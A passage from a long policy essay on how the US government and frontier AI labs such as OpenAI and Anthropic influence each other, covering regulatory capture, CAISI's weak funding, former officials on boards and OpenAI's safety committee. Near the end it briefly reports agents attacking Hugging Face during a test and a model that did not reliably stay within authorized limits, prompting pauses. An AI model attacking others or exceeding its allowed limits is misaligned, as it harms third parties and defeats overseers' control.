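He doubted, though he did not rule out, that a lab with such risks would ever file an S-1, the document required before a company sells shares to the American public. But Anthropic listed its shares two months later, and investors who knew about the warnings bought them anyway, perhaps because shareholders can lose no more than they paid. If a disaster cost more than the company was worth, the company would go bankrupt and the victims would bear the rest. Limited liability therefore gives owners much less reason to seek a takeover than Karp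 supposes, although it gives the public a reason to want one.

Congress can also limit extreme liability without buying the companies that face it. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators of nuclear reactors carry private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, and the law caps what they must pay beyond that. Most American reactors are still privately owned. A lab worried about ruinous lawsuits would probably ask for a similar cap before it asked for government ownership.

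### Binding law without ownership

Others think the current arrangements need a statute, which a change of ownership would not provide. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the Super Intelligence Force lacks a durable strategy authorized by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Her colleague Josh Gottheimer asked whether it would produce concrete protections or serve as public relations. Amodei's request for legislation in late November also fits this view, although his company would have to obey the resulting law.

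A statute would avoid each problem with relying on labs' consent. It would bind a lab that had declined to sign the accord, courts could enforce it, and it would still apply after a change of chief executive or president. It would also let the government prosecute a lab without damaging its own investment. Congress could require labs to report incidents, submit models for testing or obtain a license before release, in any combination.

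The administration might next ask for such a law when the task force submits its report, but the report will go to Trump, who called concerns about AI risk a "hoax" in several posts in September.

### Misuse and clumsiness

That attitude points to a weakness in the case for formal power. A legal power protects the public only if its holder wants to use it well. A president who thinks the risks are imaginary could leave a licensing law unenforced, or refuse licenses to labs whose executives had criticized him. With a friendly Senate, he could also fill Sanders's commission with nominees who shared his view of the labs. The blogger jhallard worries about a government that rewards compliant labs and punishes resistant ones, since the compliant labs may not be the best.

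Officials can also use formal power clumsily. In jhallard's imagined conflict, the Pentagon begins by forcing a lab to hand over an existing model on the government's terms. It succeeds, but competitors have better models within three months, and the Pentagon has to start again with a lab that is now less willing to help. As investors pull back, the state must guarantee the lab's debts to prevent a wider financial crisis, and it ends up responsible for a company it had only wanted to buy from. The Cairo Review's essay adds that each time Washington extends its power over American models, customers have more reason to choose open models, many of them Chinese, that Washington cannot switch off.

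Defenders of formal control can fairly answer that informal influence is open to the same abuse and is harder to challenge. A company can take a written order to court, as Anthropic did with the supply-chain designation, and Congress can amend a bad law, but a company has nothing to appeal when it gets a threatening phone call. The danger of misuse is a reason to prefer narrow statutes with published procedures to broad discretion, whether officials use it through an export letter or in a private conversation.

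The clumsiness of formal powers is harder to fix with legislation, because officials cannot specify in advance exactly how training should change a model and may not notice if a lab does the work badly. To write sensible rules or check whether companies follow them, the government needs people who understand how labs operate, and many of those people work at the labs or have recently left them.

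## The view that the ties cost both sides their independence

Advocates of informal ties and advocates of formal powers both think the state needs some influence over the labs, though they disagree about how much it has. Other critics think close ties are themselves harmful. A lab that employs retired spies may stop refusing government requests it should refuse, and officials who hope to work at a lab may stop supervising it. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the National Security Agency (NSA), called Paul Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board a betrayal of everyone's rights, and other critics have filed an ethics complaint about Detachment 201.

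### Four tests of independence

An outsider can judge whether a lab and the government deal at arm's length by asking whether either side can refuse the other, who pays whom, whether they disclose their dealings, and whether the regulator can still punish the lab.

A right to refuse means little if refusing has consequences beyond the matter in dispute. A customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can go elsewhere, and the supplier loses the sale. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the Pentagon could have canceled Anthropic's contract and chosen another vendor, but the government labeled the company a supply-chain risk instead. Officials also need to be free to refuse, and an agency whose analysts rely on one lab's model will find it hard to turn that lab down.

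Payment under an ordinary contract is made openly and for something specific. Financial ties threaten independence when they give the supervisor a stake in the company's success, as a government shareholding would, or when an official who oversees a lab hopes for a paid job there later.

The government has become less open about its work with AI labs in 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models under voluntary agreements with the labs. In May the department removed a section of its website about the agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. On June 26 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two senior White House officials about reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Without those findings,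 nobody outside the government can check whether the center was too lenient with a lab.

The government has to be able to punish companies that are on good terms with officials. Commerce's June order hit Anthropic, which had already fallen out with the administration, so it doesn't show how officials would treat a favored company.

Officials who punish at their own discretion, without published rules, keep that power but leave the lab unable to refuse them safely.

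### How labs might capture their overseers

Older theories of regulatory capture explain it by material self-interest, as when an industry offers regulators jobs or helps legislators who then pressure them. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the law professor James Kwak (2014) argued that this explanation is incomplete. Federal bank regulators spent most of the two decades before the 2008 crisis loosening rules as the banks wished, and many seem to have believed they were serving the public. Kwak proposed three ways an industry can shape such beliefs without bribes or good arguments. Regulators are more likely to adopt positions held by people they see as members of their own group (identity), by people they look up to socially, economically or intellectually (status), and by people in their own social networks (relationships).

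Kwak draws on experiments in which trivial differences changed behavior. Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoons more than they trusted other trainees, although the army had assigned the platoons at random. In a bargaining game, players offered more money to people labeled "stars" after a trivia quiz, though the labels were effectively random. He also tells of an executive at a large financial institution who introduced himself to a visitor he took for an official of the new consumer protection bureau. The visitor replied, "No, I'm one of you," and named their actual employer, a bank regulator.

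All three mechanisms could operate between Washington and the labs. Researchers move between labs and government, so the two sides are, as Kwak wrote of finance, "really the same people, only at different points in their careers". Lab researchers also earn much more than officials and usually know more about the subject, which gives them status. The executives in Detachment 201 meet generals as fellow officers, and the Swiss experiment suggests that sharing a uniform makes some difference.

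Regulators' sense of identity can also work against an industry. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the Environmental Protection Agency, which attracts people who already want to protect the environment. Some of the government's AI testers joined because they fear what the models might do. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, heads AI safety at CAISI, and his past at a lab is only weak evidence that he favors labs.

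Plausible mechanisms do not show that capture has happened. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided an outcome, because officials always have other reasons for their beliefs. When readers asked for proof, Kwak (2016) admitted in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that it is hard to find data on how many regulators' children go to school with lobbyists' children.

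Daniel Carpenter and David Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, the volume that contains Kwak's chapter, set a much stricter test for capture than most accusers apply. They define capture as a process in which an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Anyone alleging it should therefore state in refutable terms what the public interest requires, and show that policy moved away from that and toward the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended the shift and that its actions could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of it. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding". Carpenter and Moss think airline regulation in the early 1970s comes closest to meeting it, but they find the evidence incomplete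 even there.

The halt to CAISI's publications is a useful test of this view. The public is arguably better off with independent test results, although officials could answer that results show attackers where a model is weak. If the reports are right, policy did shift, and labs with embarrassing results may have benefited. But the reports describe an order from the administration, and by August OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the center more money and support, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. On this evidence, the halt is a case of secrecy and perhaps political control, but not proven capture by the labs.

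Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which only reduces the good that regulation does. In the volume's conclusion, they suspect that most, and perhaps all, regulatory systems are weakly captured and that strong capture is far less common. So some lab influence over the people who test models would be a poor reason to abolish the testing. The labs' influence could matter more in keeping Congress from passing laws, though anyone alleging this would have to show that the labs' lobbying, rather than ordinary gridlock, stopped a bill.

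### How the state might bend the labs

Governments can also use these ties to push a lab toward surveillance, censorship or military aims that it would otherwise decline. The two uses that Anthropic ruled out for the Pentagon were the ones it considered most dangerous.

Huddleston and DeHaven also worry about speech and privacy. A government with a large stake in an AI company could influence what its chatbot may say, including criticism of the government. It might also obtain what users type. Agencies already use commercial brokers to buy personal data they could not otherwise collect, and Huddleston and DeHaven ask whether a share in an AI company would become another such loophole. They are writing about ownership, but an official who asks a friendly executive for the same favor would leave fewer records than a shareholder would.

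American law forbids some of this, but violations are hard to detect. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. A few weeks later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, it rejected a challenge by people who said federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts, because the plaintiffs could not trace the removals to that pressure. A user whose chatbot had become more cautious about a political subject would have the same difficulty tracing the change to government pressure.

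Adam Thierer's essay for the R Street Institute warns against "AI socialism" and also against "state corporatism", in which companies remain private while the government shares in their profits and steers their choices. Thierer also calls equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships" nationalization, and he objects to them even when the AI companies propose them. He argues that officials would have to decide which firms deserve support and which technical approaches to develop, when it is competition that reveals the answers. He would rely on broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

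David Sacks has likewise warned of a fusion of companies and government. Transformer lists Sacks, a venture capitalist, and "several business leaders" among the people with the president's ear who fought over the June restrictions on Anthropic. A few investors and executives whom the president trusts can bring about such a fusion without government shareholdings or a statute.

Carpenter and Moss's standard can be adapted to this direction of influence. An accuser would need to show that a lab published a commitment, that it later changed its position toward what officials wanted, and that officials caused the change. OpenAI's removal of its general ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 meets the first two conditions. But a company that wanted defense contracts had its own reasons to drop the ban. Nakasone joined the board five months later, so his appointment cannot have caused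 the change and may have resulted from the company's turn toward defense work.

### The cost abroad

Foreigners have less reason than Americans to wait for proof that the labs have lost their independence. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts take Anthropic's engineers at the NSA, and the company's clash with the Pentagon, as proof that Washington will not let private values override its security claims. Nakasone's move to OpenAI's board, the use of the Defense Production Act in 2023 and the deployment of models in classified systems all strengthen the impression of a state weapons project. American analysts, in turn, often assume that China's private labs are nationalized in all but name. The essay calls both readings incomplete and warns that each government may respond to the other's supposed militarization by pulling its own labs closer.

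The same kind of evidence can support such suspicions in any country. When the US government urged its allies to keep the Chinese company Huawei out of their telephone networks, it pointed to the founder's military past and to a Chinese law that obliges companies to assist intelligence work. A European official could now point to similar evidence about an American lab.

Governments have acted on such suspicion before. In June 2014, a year after Snowden's disclosures, Germany's interior ministry said it would end a contract with the American carrier Verizon, citing the ties between foreign intelligence agencies and companies. Chinese open models could gain customers from similar suspicion today, but there is still little evidence that American labs have lost much business. Anthropic kept growing after Commerce cut off foreign users in June, so any flight of foreign customers cannot have been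 large. That order also used formal power, which would have alarmed foreign buyers even if no lab had ever hired a former official.

Ties probably do more damage to foreign trust in American oversight. Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, is also the country's intelligence chief. According to NIST, its parent standards institute, CAISI (since renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI) has instructions to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A foreign regulator who received a clean test report on an American model from this center would have good reason to repeat the test.

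### Embedded autonomy

The best answer to these worries comes from the sociologist Peter Evans's *Embedded Autonomy* (1995), which compares how Brazil, India and South Korea tried to build computer industries in the 1970s and 1980s. Evans thought it was unproductive to ask how much a state intervenes, because every state does, and asked instead what kind of state intervenes well.

Evans answers that the state needs two things that seem to conflict. The first is a bureaucracy that recruits selectively on merit and rewards long careers, so that its members share a purpose and can act against the wishes of any one company. He calls this autonomy. The second is dense, institutionalized ties to industry, through which officials and companies keep negotiating goals and policies. He calls this embeddedness. Officials without ties would lack information and could not rely on private firms to carry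 out their plans. A state with ties but no solid bureaucracy could not rise above the interests of the companies it deals with. *The Always Embedded State* (2018), a later review of such theories, credits the bureaucracy with letting states form a coherent industrial policy and avoid predatory practices.

South Korea came closest to the ideal. Its officials prodded and supported private companies, and by the end of the 1980s it had the largest and most robust industry of the three countries. Brazil and India also had successes, but they devoted scarce capacity to restrictive rules and state-owned computer makers, which left them less able to help private firms keep up with the world market. The comparison therefore counts against both nationalization and cutting ties.

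Evans's account endorses only some kinds of close ties. In what he calls predatory states, which extract resources from their societies, personal ties are the only source of cohesion, and they are ties to individual officeholders instead of to the state as an organization. A standing forum in which all the labs meet career officials would count as embeddedness. An executive who can call the president directly fits the predatory pattern better. Evans also found that the Korean arrangement shut out everyone except industrialists, and he looked to Austria and the Indian state of Kerala, which included labor, for a more durable version. Applied to AI, that would mean ties to unions, independent researchers and customers as well as to labs.

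His theory has two limits here. It explains how states help an industry grow, but part of the worry about frontier labs is that they grow too fast. In his cases, the industry's success also weakened the state, because local computer firms depended less on the officials who had protected them once they were strong enough to attract partners such as IBM. Labs worth more than a trillion dollars may already have passed that point.

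### Which of Evans's conditions hold in Washington

Washington has many ties to the labs. The evidence on the bureaucracy is worse, and it is clearest at CAISI because testing frontier models is the agency's main job.

Transformer reports that the center's technical staff is widely regarded as among the strongest in Washington, but the center has struggled to keep a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. That hostility has little to do with Burns's merit, though someone who fears capture might still welcome the removal of a lab's former employee. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The Associated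 Press reported in November that the center still had no permanent leader.

Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, and half of a two-year loan brings its funds for 2026 to about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and kept them confidential, but the British institute has evidently given the labs more findings that they can publish.

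People with different politics agree that the center is short of resources. The think tank IFP considers the center's budget too small for the tasks the administration has assigned it. America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says the federal government lacked the "staff, mandate, and technical capacity" to foresee where AI was going, and recommends that Congress protect the center's mission from political turnover. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in January that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop 2026).

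The center would be autonomous only if its findings influenced decisions even when they displeased someone. CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before Commerce restricted it, yet Transformer found that the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a contest among presidential advisers. No law requires the labs or other departments to listen to the center. Since the restriction, officials have asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Some observers hope this closeness will bring the center money and prominence, but it would also make unwelcome findings easier to suppress.

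The center's assignments lean toward promotion too. A March presentation (NIST, 2026) listed its focus areas, starting with spreading AI through the American economy and shaping the international environment in favor of American AI. The list also included secure deployment and protection from adversaries, but nothing about restraining an American lab. Evans thought promotion usually served industrial growth better than policing did, so this mandate might suit a country trying to build up its labs, but it is an odd one for the office that is supposed to notice when a lab's product is dangerous.

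Other agencies have more of what Evans looked for. The NSA recruits selectively, keeps people for whole careers and employs a large technical staff. But it uses the labs' models for its own operations, so it would be judging its suppliers. The Justice Department and Commerce's export officials can act against a lab, but their independence has been less secure since January 2025, when Trump ordered a new employment category that makes career officials in policy jobs easier to dismiss.

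Britain's AI Security Institute shows that an expert office can be close to political power without being weakened by it. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ became its interim director in 2025. The institute has no regulatory powers, but it passes its findings to agencies that do and has the money to keep producing them. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee considered in June, would write the American center's role into law and raise its annual funding to $20 million. The bill would make the center harder for a president to abolish, but labs could still ignore its advice.

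## Former officials on boards and advisory councils

Washington has struggled to find a permanent head for CAISI, but the labs have had little trouble recruiting people who once ran much larger parts of the government. How much influence these recruits give the state depends on the powers of their positions and whom they answer to.

### Who sits where

Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024, four months after he stepped down as head of both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, and immediately joined its Safety and Security Committee. He also ran a national defense institute and advised the chancellor at his university, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024). He has one vote on a board that has since grown. In July 2026, OpenAI added the chief executives of the digital bank Nubank and of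 BNY Mellon, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent in September 2026. Raj still described him as a technology adviser to the US government in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. Christiano sits on the Safety and Security Committee and attends board meetings of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, as a nonvoting observer. A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars executive-branch employees from working on matters that affect the finances of an organization they serve as a director, unless they get a waiver. If Christiano keeps both roles without a waiver, he must stay out of government decisions about OpenAI, and the government loses his judgment on one of the labs it most needs to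 understand.

OpenAI created the post of senior counselor for national security modernization for Dan Driscoll, the former Army Secretary, who has no board seat. He will mainly help American allies use AI and explain to the company's teams what security institutions need. According to press reports that Constantin cites, he left the Pentagon after months of tension with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and he was a law-school classmate of Vice President JD Vance. He may improve OpenAI's access to the White House while making its dealings with the Pentagon harder. It therefore makes little sense to treat a former official as a representative of "the state", since people in government rarely all agree.

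At Anthropic, the most important position held by a former official is on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the board. The trust holds a special class of stock with which it elects a majority of the directors and can remove them, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a defense think tank, became a trustee in June 2025. Anthropic says he previously worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon.

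The other trustees have changed often. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was a trustee in April 2026 but had left by October. Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, joined in July. In October Anthropic added the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, who belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government on defense, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. Stubbs was therefore advising the government on defense while helping to choose the directors of a company that was fighting the Pentagon in court. His appointment brought the Trust to four trustees for five seats, including its chair, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah.

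One of Anthropic's seven directors, Chris Liddell, worked in the White House during Trump's first term. He and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Liddell's background is in corporate finance and White House administration, so he links Anthropic to Trump's circle more than to the security services. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had not made clear whether Liddell was one of the Trust's appointees when they reached a board majority in April 2026.

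That August, Anthropic (2025) also announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council with eleven members. They include Fontaine; former senators Roy Blunt, a Republican, and Jon Tester, a Democrat; Patrick Shanahan, a former acting defense secretary; David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA; Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA; and two former heads of the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal. Anthropic listed two others, Josh Hodges and Mike Kuiken, as serving members of the commission that advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. The council's job is to find uses for Anthropic's models in defense, intelligence and science and to deepen the company's partnerships with government. Reuters noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind had announced anything similar.

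Fontaine's two roles are in tension. As a trustee he helps keep the company to its mission despite commercial pressure, and as a council member he helps it win government work. If he concluded that a military use was unsafe, he would be judging a business he had helped build.

The other large labs have fewer comparable people, or employ them as executives. Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, joined Meta's board in April 2025, left it that December and returned in January 2026 as president and vice chairman. Robert Kimmitt, a former deputy Treasury secretary and senior diplomat, became Meta's lead independent director in 2020. Google's parent, Alphabet, had no retired general or intelligence chief among its directors in 2025. Its best-known tie was through Eric Schmidt, who chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board from 2016 while he was still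 Alphabet's executive chairman. SpaceX, which absorbed xAI, hired Terrence O'Shaughnessy, a retired general who had led US Northern Command. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, was a government employee for several months in 2025.

### What a seat carries

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, whose directors can vote on the largest decisions, including who runs the company. Each director may also inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, and Delaware courts expect boards to use that access. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about a deadly listeria outbreak at an ice cream maker, the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor the risks most central to the business. For a frontier lab, those surely include dangerous models and escaped agents, so Nakasone has a legal reason to ask about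 them.

A former official on an AI lab's board has no legal duty to tell the government what he learns there. He owes duties of care and loyalty to the company and its shareholders, and he could be sued for telling a former colleague at the NSA about an unreleased model without the company's consent. The state can still subpoena information, but it could do that without any former officials on the board.

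Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This does not bring the public, or the government, into the boardroom. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the legal form permits directors to weigh public interests without making them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. The government could meet that condition by buying a small stake, which would give it a right to sue that it would not get from having a friendly director.

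A trustee has less immediate power than a director. The Trust cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, although the directors it elects could. Founders and employees acting together can also overrule the Trust, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Members of the advisory council have no vote and no right to see information the company withholds.

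Unlike other directors, retired officers who draw retired pay are still subject to military law, and the services can recall them to active duty. In November 2025 the Pentagon threatened to recall Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain, and court-martial him for appearing in a video that reminded troops they could refuse illegal orders. A retired general on a lab's board might hesitate to publicly oppose the Defense Department after that episode. The threat of recall would put personal pressure on him, but it would not give the Pentagon the right to direct his vote.

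Edward Snowden assumed a much closer connection. Roytburg (2024), in *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision to put a former NSA director*, quotes him telling people never to trust OpenAI or its products, because there could be "only one reason" to put a former head of the agency on a board. He did not name the reason, but given his history he presumably meant surveillance of users. OpenAI (2024) said it wanted help protecting its training computers, model weights and customers' data, and learning how AI could defend hospitals, schools and banks against attack. It may also have wanted respectability. Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board* places the appointment among the company's efforts to convince skeptics, after several senior employees had accused it of putting speed before safety. Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called Nakasone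 a "huge get".

Snowden offered no evidence that user data had changed hands. A director would be an odd channel for it, because directors do not run the servers and the NSA had an easier way to get data. When Nakasone joined the board, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government compel American communications providers to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. It is harder to dismiss the more modest suspicion that a board with a former NSA chief on it would contest such demands less vigorously. Such a board might also know better which demands to contest. Outsiders cannot tell, because the orders are secret.

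OpenAI's stated reason for appointing Nakasone matches one thing the government wants from the labs, the protection of model weights from foreign spies. Because OpenAI and the government share this interest, the government benefits if he makes the company harder to steal from, whether or not he ever speaks to an official about it.

### What the law forbids former officials to do

The main federal restriction on former officials is another criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 207. It permanently bars them from contacting the government on someone else's behalf to influence it on a specific matter, such as a contract or lawsuit, on which they worked personally and substantially. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under their responsibility during their final year in government. For one year after leaving their posts, senior officials may not contact their former department to seek any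 official action on someone else's behalf. Cabinet members and a few others face a broader version of this ban for two years.

Section 1045 of the defense authorization act for 2018 goes further for the military. Three- and four-star generals and admirals, and civilians of equivalent grade, may not lobby the Defense Department for two years after they leave. One- and two-star officers must wait a year. The section also bars behind-the-scenes support for lobbying, such as planning another person's meeting, which the older statute mostly allows.

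None of these rules stops a former official from joining a lab's board. Nakasone could join OpenAI four months after leaving the NSA as long as he did not lobby the Pentagon for it, and his two-year ban under section 1045 ran out during 2026. Luber joined Anthropic's council about three months after retiring. He could not yet ask the NSA for anything on the company's behalf, but he could tell Anthropic what the agency was likely to want. Driscoll's one-year ban on approaching his old department lasts until September 2027, but his new job centers on allied governments, and the ban does not restrict an American company's approaches to them.

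Congress wrote these limits to stop companies from using former officials to influence the government, and saw less need to regulate influence in the other direction. If a serving official asks Driscoll to pass on a request to OpenAI's leaders, or asks Nakasone what the board thinks of a proposed rule, neither statute forbids the conversation. The state can therefore legally seek their help, but it depends on their willingness to give it.

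### Directors whom the state chooses

The government can require some companies to seat directors who have duties to it. A foreign company that buys an American defense contractor doing classified work must usually accept an agreement that keeps it from the classified information. Under a common version, the special security agreement, the Defense Department approves outside directors who are American citizens, can hold clearances and have no earlier ties to the buyer. They must outnumber the foreign owner's representatives on the board. They also sit on a security committee that oversees compliance with the agreement, reports on it to the government and must disclose violations. BAE Systems, the British arms maker, runs its American business this way, and Michael Chertoff, a former homeland security secretary, once chaired that business's board. His background was much like Nakasone's, but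 he held his position under an agreement with the government.

When Nippon Steel of Japan bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" that entitles it to appoint an independent director and lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters or sending production abroad. The veto has mattered more than the director so far. In September 2025 US Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that the president would use his power to block it.

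The government took much fuller control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In September 2008 their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, placed both in conservatorship under a law Congress had passed that summer, which gave it all the powers of their shareholders, officers and directors. It replaced the chief executives and later appointed new boards, whose members owe their duties solely to the regulator. Both companies remain in conservatorship. In March 2025 the agency's new head, William Pulte, removed many of the directors and made himself chairman of both companies. The boards can no longer refuse a government request because it would hurt shareholders, which is the reason a lab's directors would normally give for refusing one.

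The government can appoint a company's directors without gaining the power to instruct them. When Congress created the satellite company Comsat in 1962, it let the president name three of the fifteen directors, subject to Senate approval. Those three had no separate duty to report to the government and served much as the other directors did. Board seats at the AI labs on the same terms would give the government little that it lacks now. The foreign-ownership agreements come closer to what officials would want, because they specify what directors must protect and report. The government could ask for similar terms as a condition of classified work, without owning shares.

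### Who gains

Most research on former officials in business measures what the companies gain. In *Politically Connected Boards of Directors and the Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (2013), Eitan Goldman, Jörg Rocholl and Jongil So used directors' past political jobs to class S&P 500 companies by party ties. They then compared the companies' federal contracts before and after the 1994 election, when Republicans won both houses of Congress. Companies with ties to the Republicans gained significantly more contract money afterward, and companies with ties to the Democrats lost it. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for industry and company characteristics. The comparison is persuasive because the election changed the value of a company's connections without any action by the company.

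*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen, tracked the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. When that senator left office, their revenue immediately fell by 24 percent and stayed lower. The lobbyists knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying largely for access. This suggests that a former official's value to an AI lab depends on who is still in power, and that Driscoll's friendship with Vance may be worth more to OpenAI than his knowledge of the Army.

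The defense industry shows how common such hiring can become. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in 2021 that 14 of the largest contractors had employed more than 1,700 former senior and procurement officials of the Defense Department in 2019. In an earlier study of 52 contractors, it found 2,435 such people in 2006 and estimated that at least 422 might have worked on contracts connected to their old agencies, including nine on the same contracts they had once handled. GAO did not show that any of them had broken the law, and its numbers are not enough to tell whether the government paid more as a result. The labs' prominent recruits number only about a dozen, although nobody has published an equivalent count of the labs' ordinary staff.

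Research on how officials behave before they leave government gives mixed results. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, and found that those who later moved to private law firms had generally enforced the rules at least as aggressively as the others, perhaps to show off their skill. By contrast, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. An official who tests AI models could plausibly behave either way, since a lab may want to hire the examiner who found the worst flaw in its product or the one who was easiest to work with.

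These studies don't measure whether the state gains influence over a company that hires its former officials. Goldman and his co-authors counted contracts, but nobody has counted the decisions that companies changed because the government wanted them to. The two leading labs offer only a crude comparison. Anthropic had eleven former officials and advisers on its council when its relations with the Pentagon collapsed early in 2026. OpenAI, with one retired general, then agreed to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. The contrast probably has more to do with Anthropic's two exclusions than with the former officials at either company. It still counts against the idea that hiring enough senior officials protects a company, and Anthropic's council also didn't bring the company round to the Pentagon's view.

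Some former officials now have personal reasons to favor their company. Anthropic's trustees hold no stake in it, but its directors may. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* records a proposed $3 million share purchase at the listing by Liddell, one of the two members of the board's safety committee. A stake of that size is ordinary for a director of a large company, but he would lose money if a dispute with Washington or a delay for safety reasons pushed down the share price.

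### OpenAI's safety committee and the pauses of 2026

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is where a former official's seat would be most likely to give the state influence over a lab's most dangerous decisions. When Nakasone joined, the committee only made recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it authority to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

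The committee then gained firmer powers through state oversight. The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's nonprofit parent, which is a charity, and OpenAI needed them not to oppose its plan to reorganize in 2025. The conditions listed by Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, included that the committee stay with the nonprofit and be able to require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. She also secured notice of significant changes to the company's governance. The two attorneys general shaped the committee's authority more visibly than the retired general who sat on it.

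In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, after its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face during a test. It paused work on its most capable models again in September. Late that month the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. The committee has explicit power to stop releases, which covers the decision to shelve Astra. Whether its authority extends to pauses in training is less clear.

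The press reported all of these as company decisions. OpenAI publishes no minutes of the committee, so outsiders cannot know whether its members ordered a halt, approved what the managers had already decided, or heard about it afterward. There is also no public evidence of how Nakasone voted or whether he spoke to anyone in government.

Christiano joined OpenAI's board after the August pause and before the September ones. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, as a rough statement of belief. He described the committee's role as overseeing how OpenAI manages risk, and hoped it would help the company raise its standards. He also asked the world to judge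 AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, outsiders can give OpenAI some credit for the pauses, but they have no basis yet for crediting the former officials on its board.

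## Security clearances for lab staff

A lab's board has room for one or two former officials, but security clearances can connect the state to many more people, including the engineers who build and run the models. A published federal rule, 32 CFR Part 117, covers these clearances, so outsiders can see fairly precisely what obligations a lab and its staff take on.

### How a company and its staff get cleared

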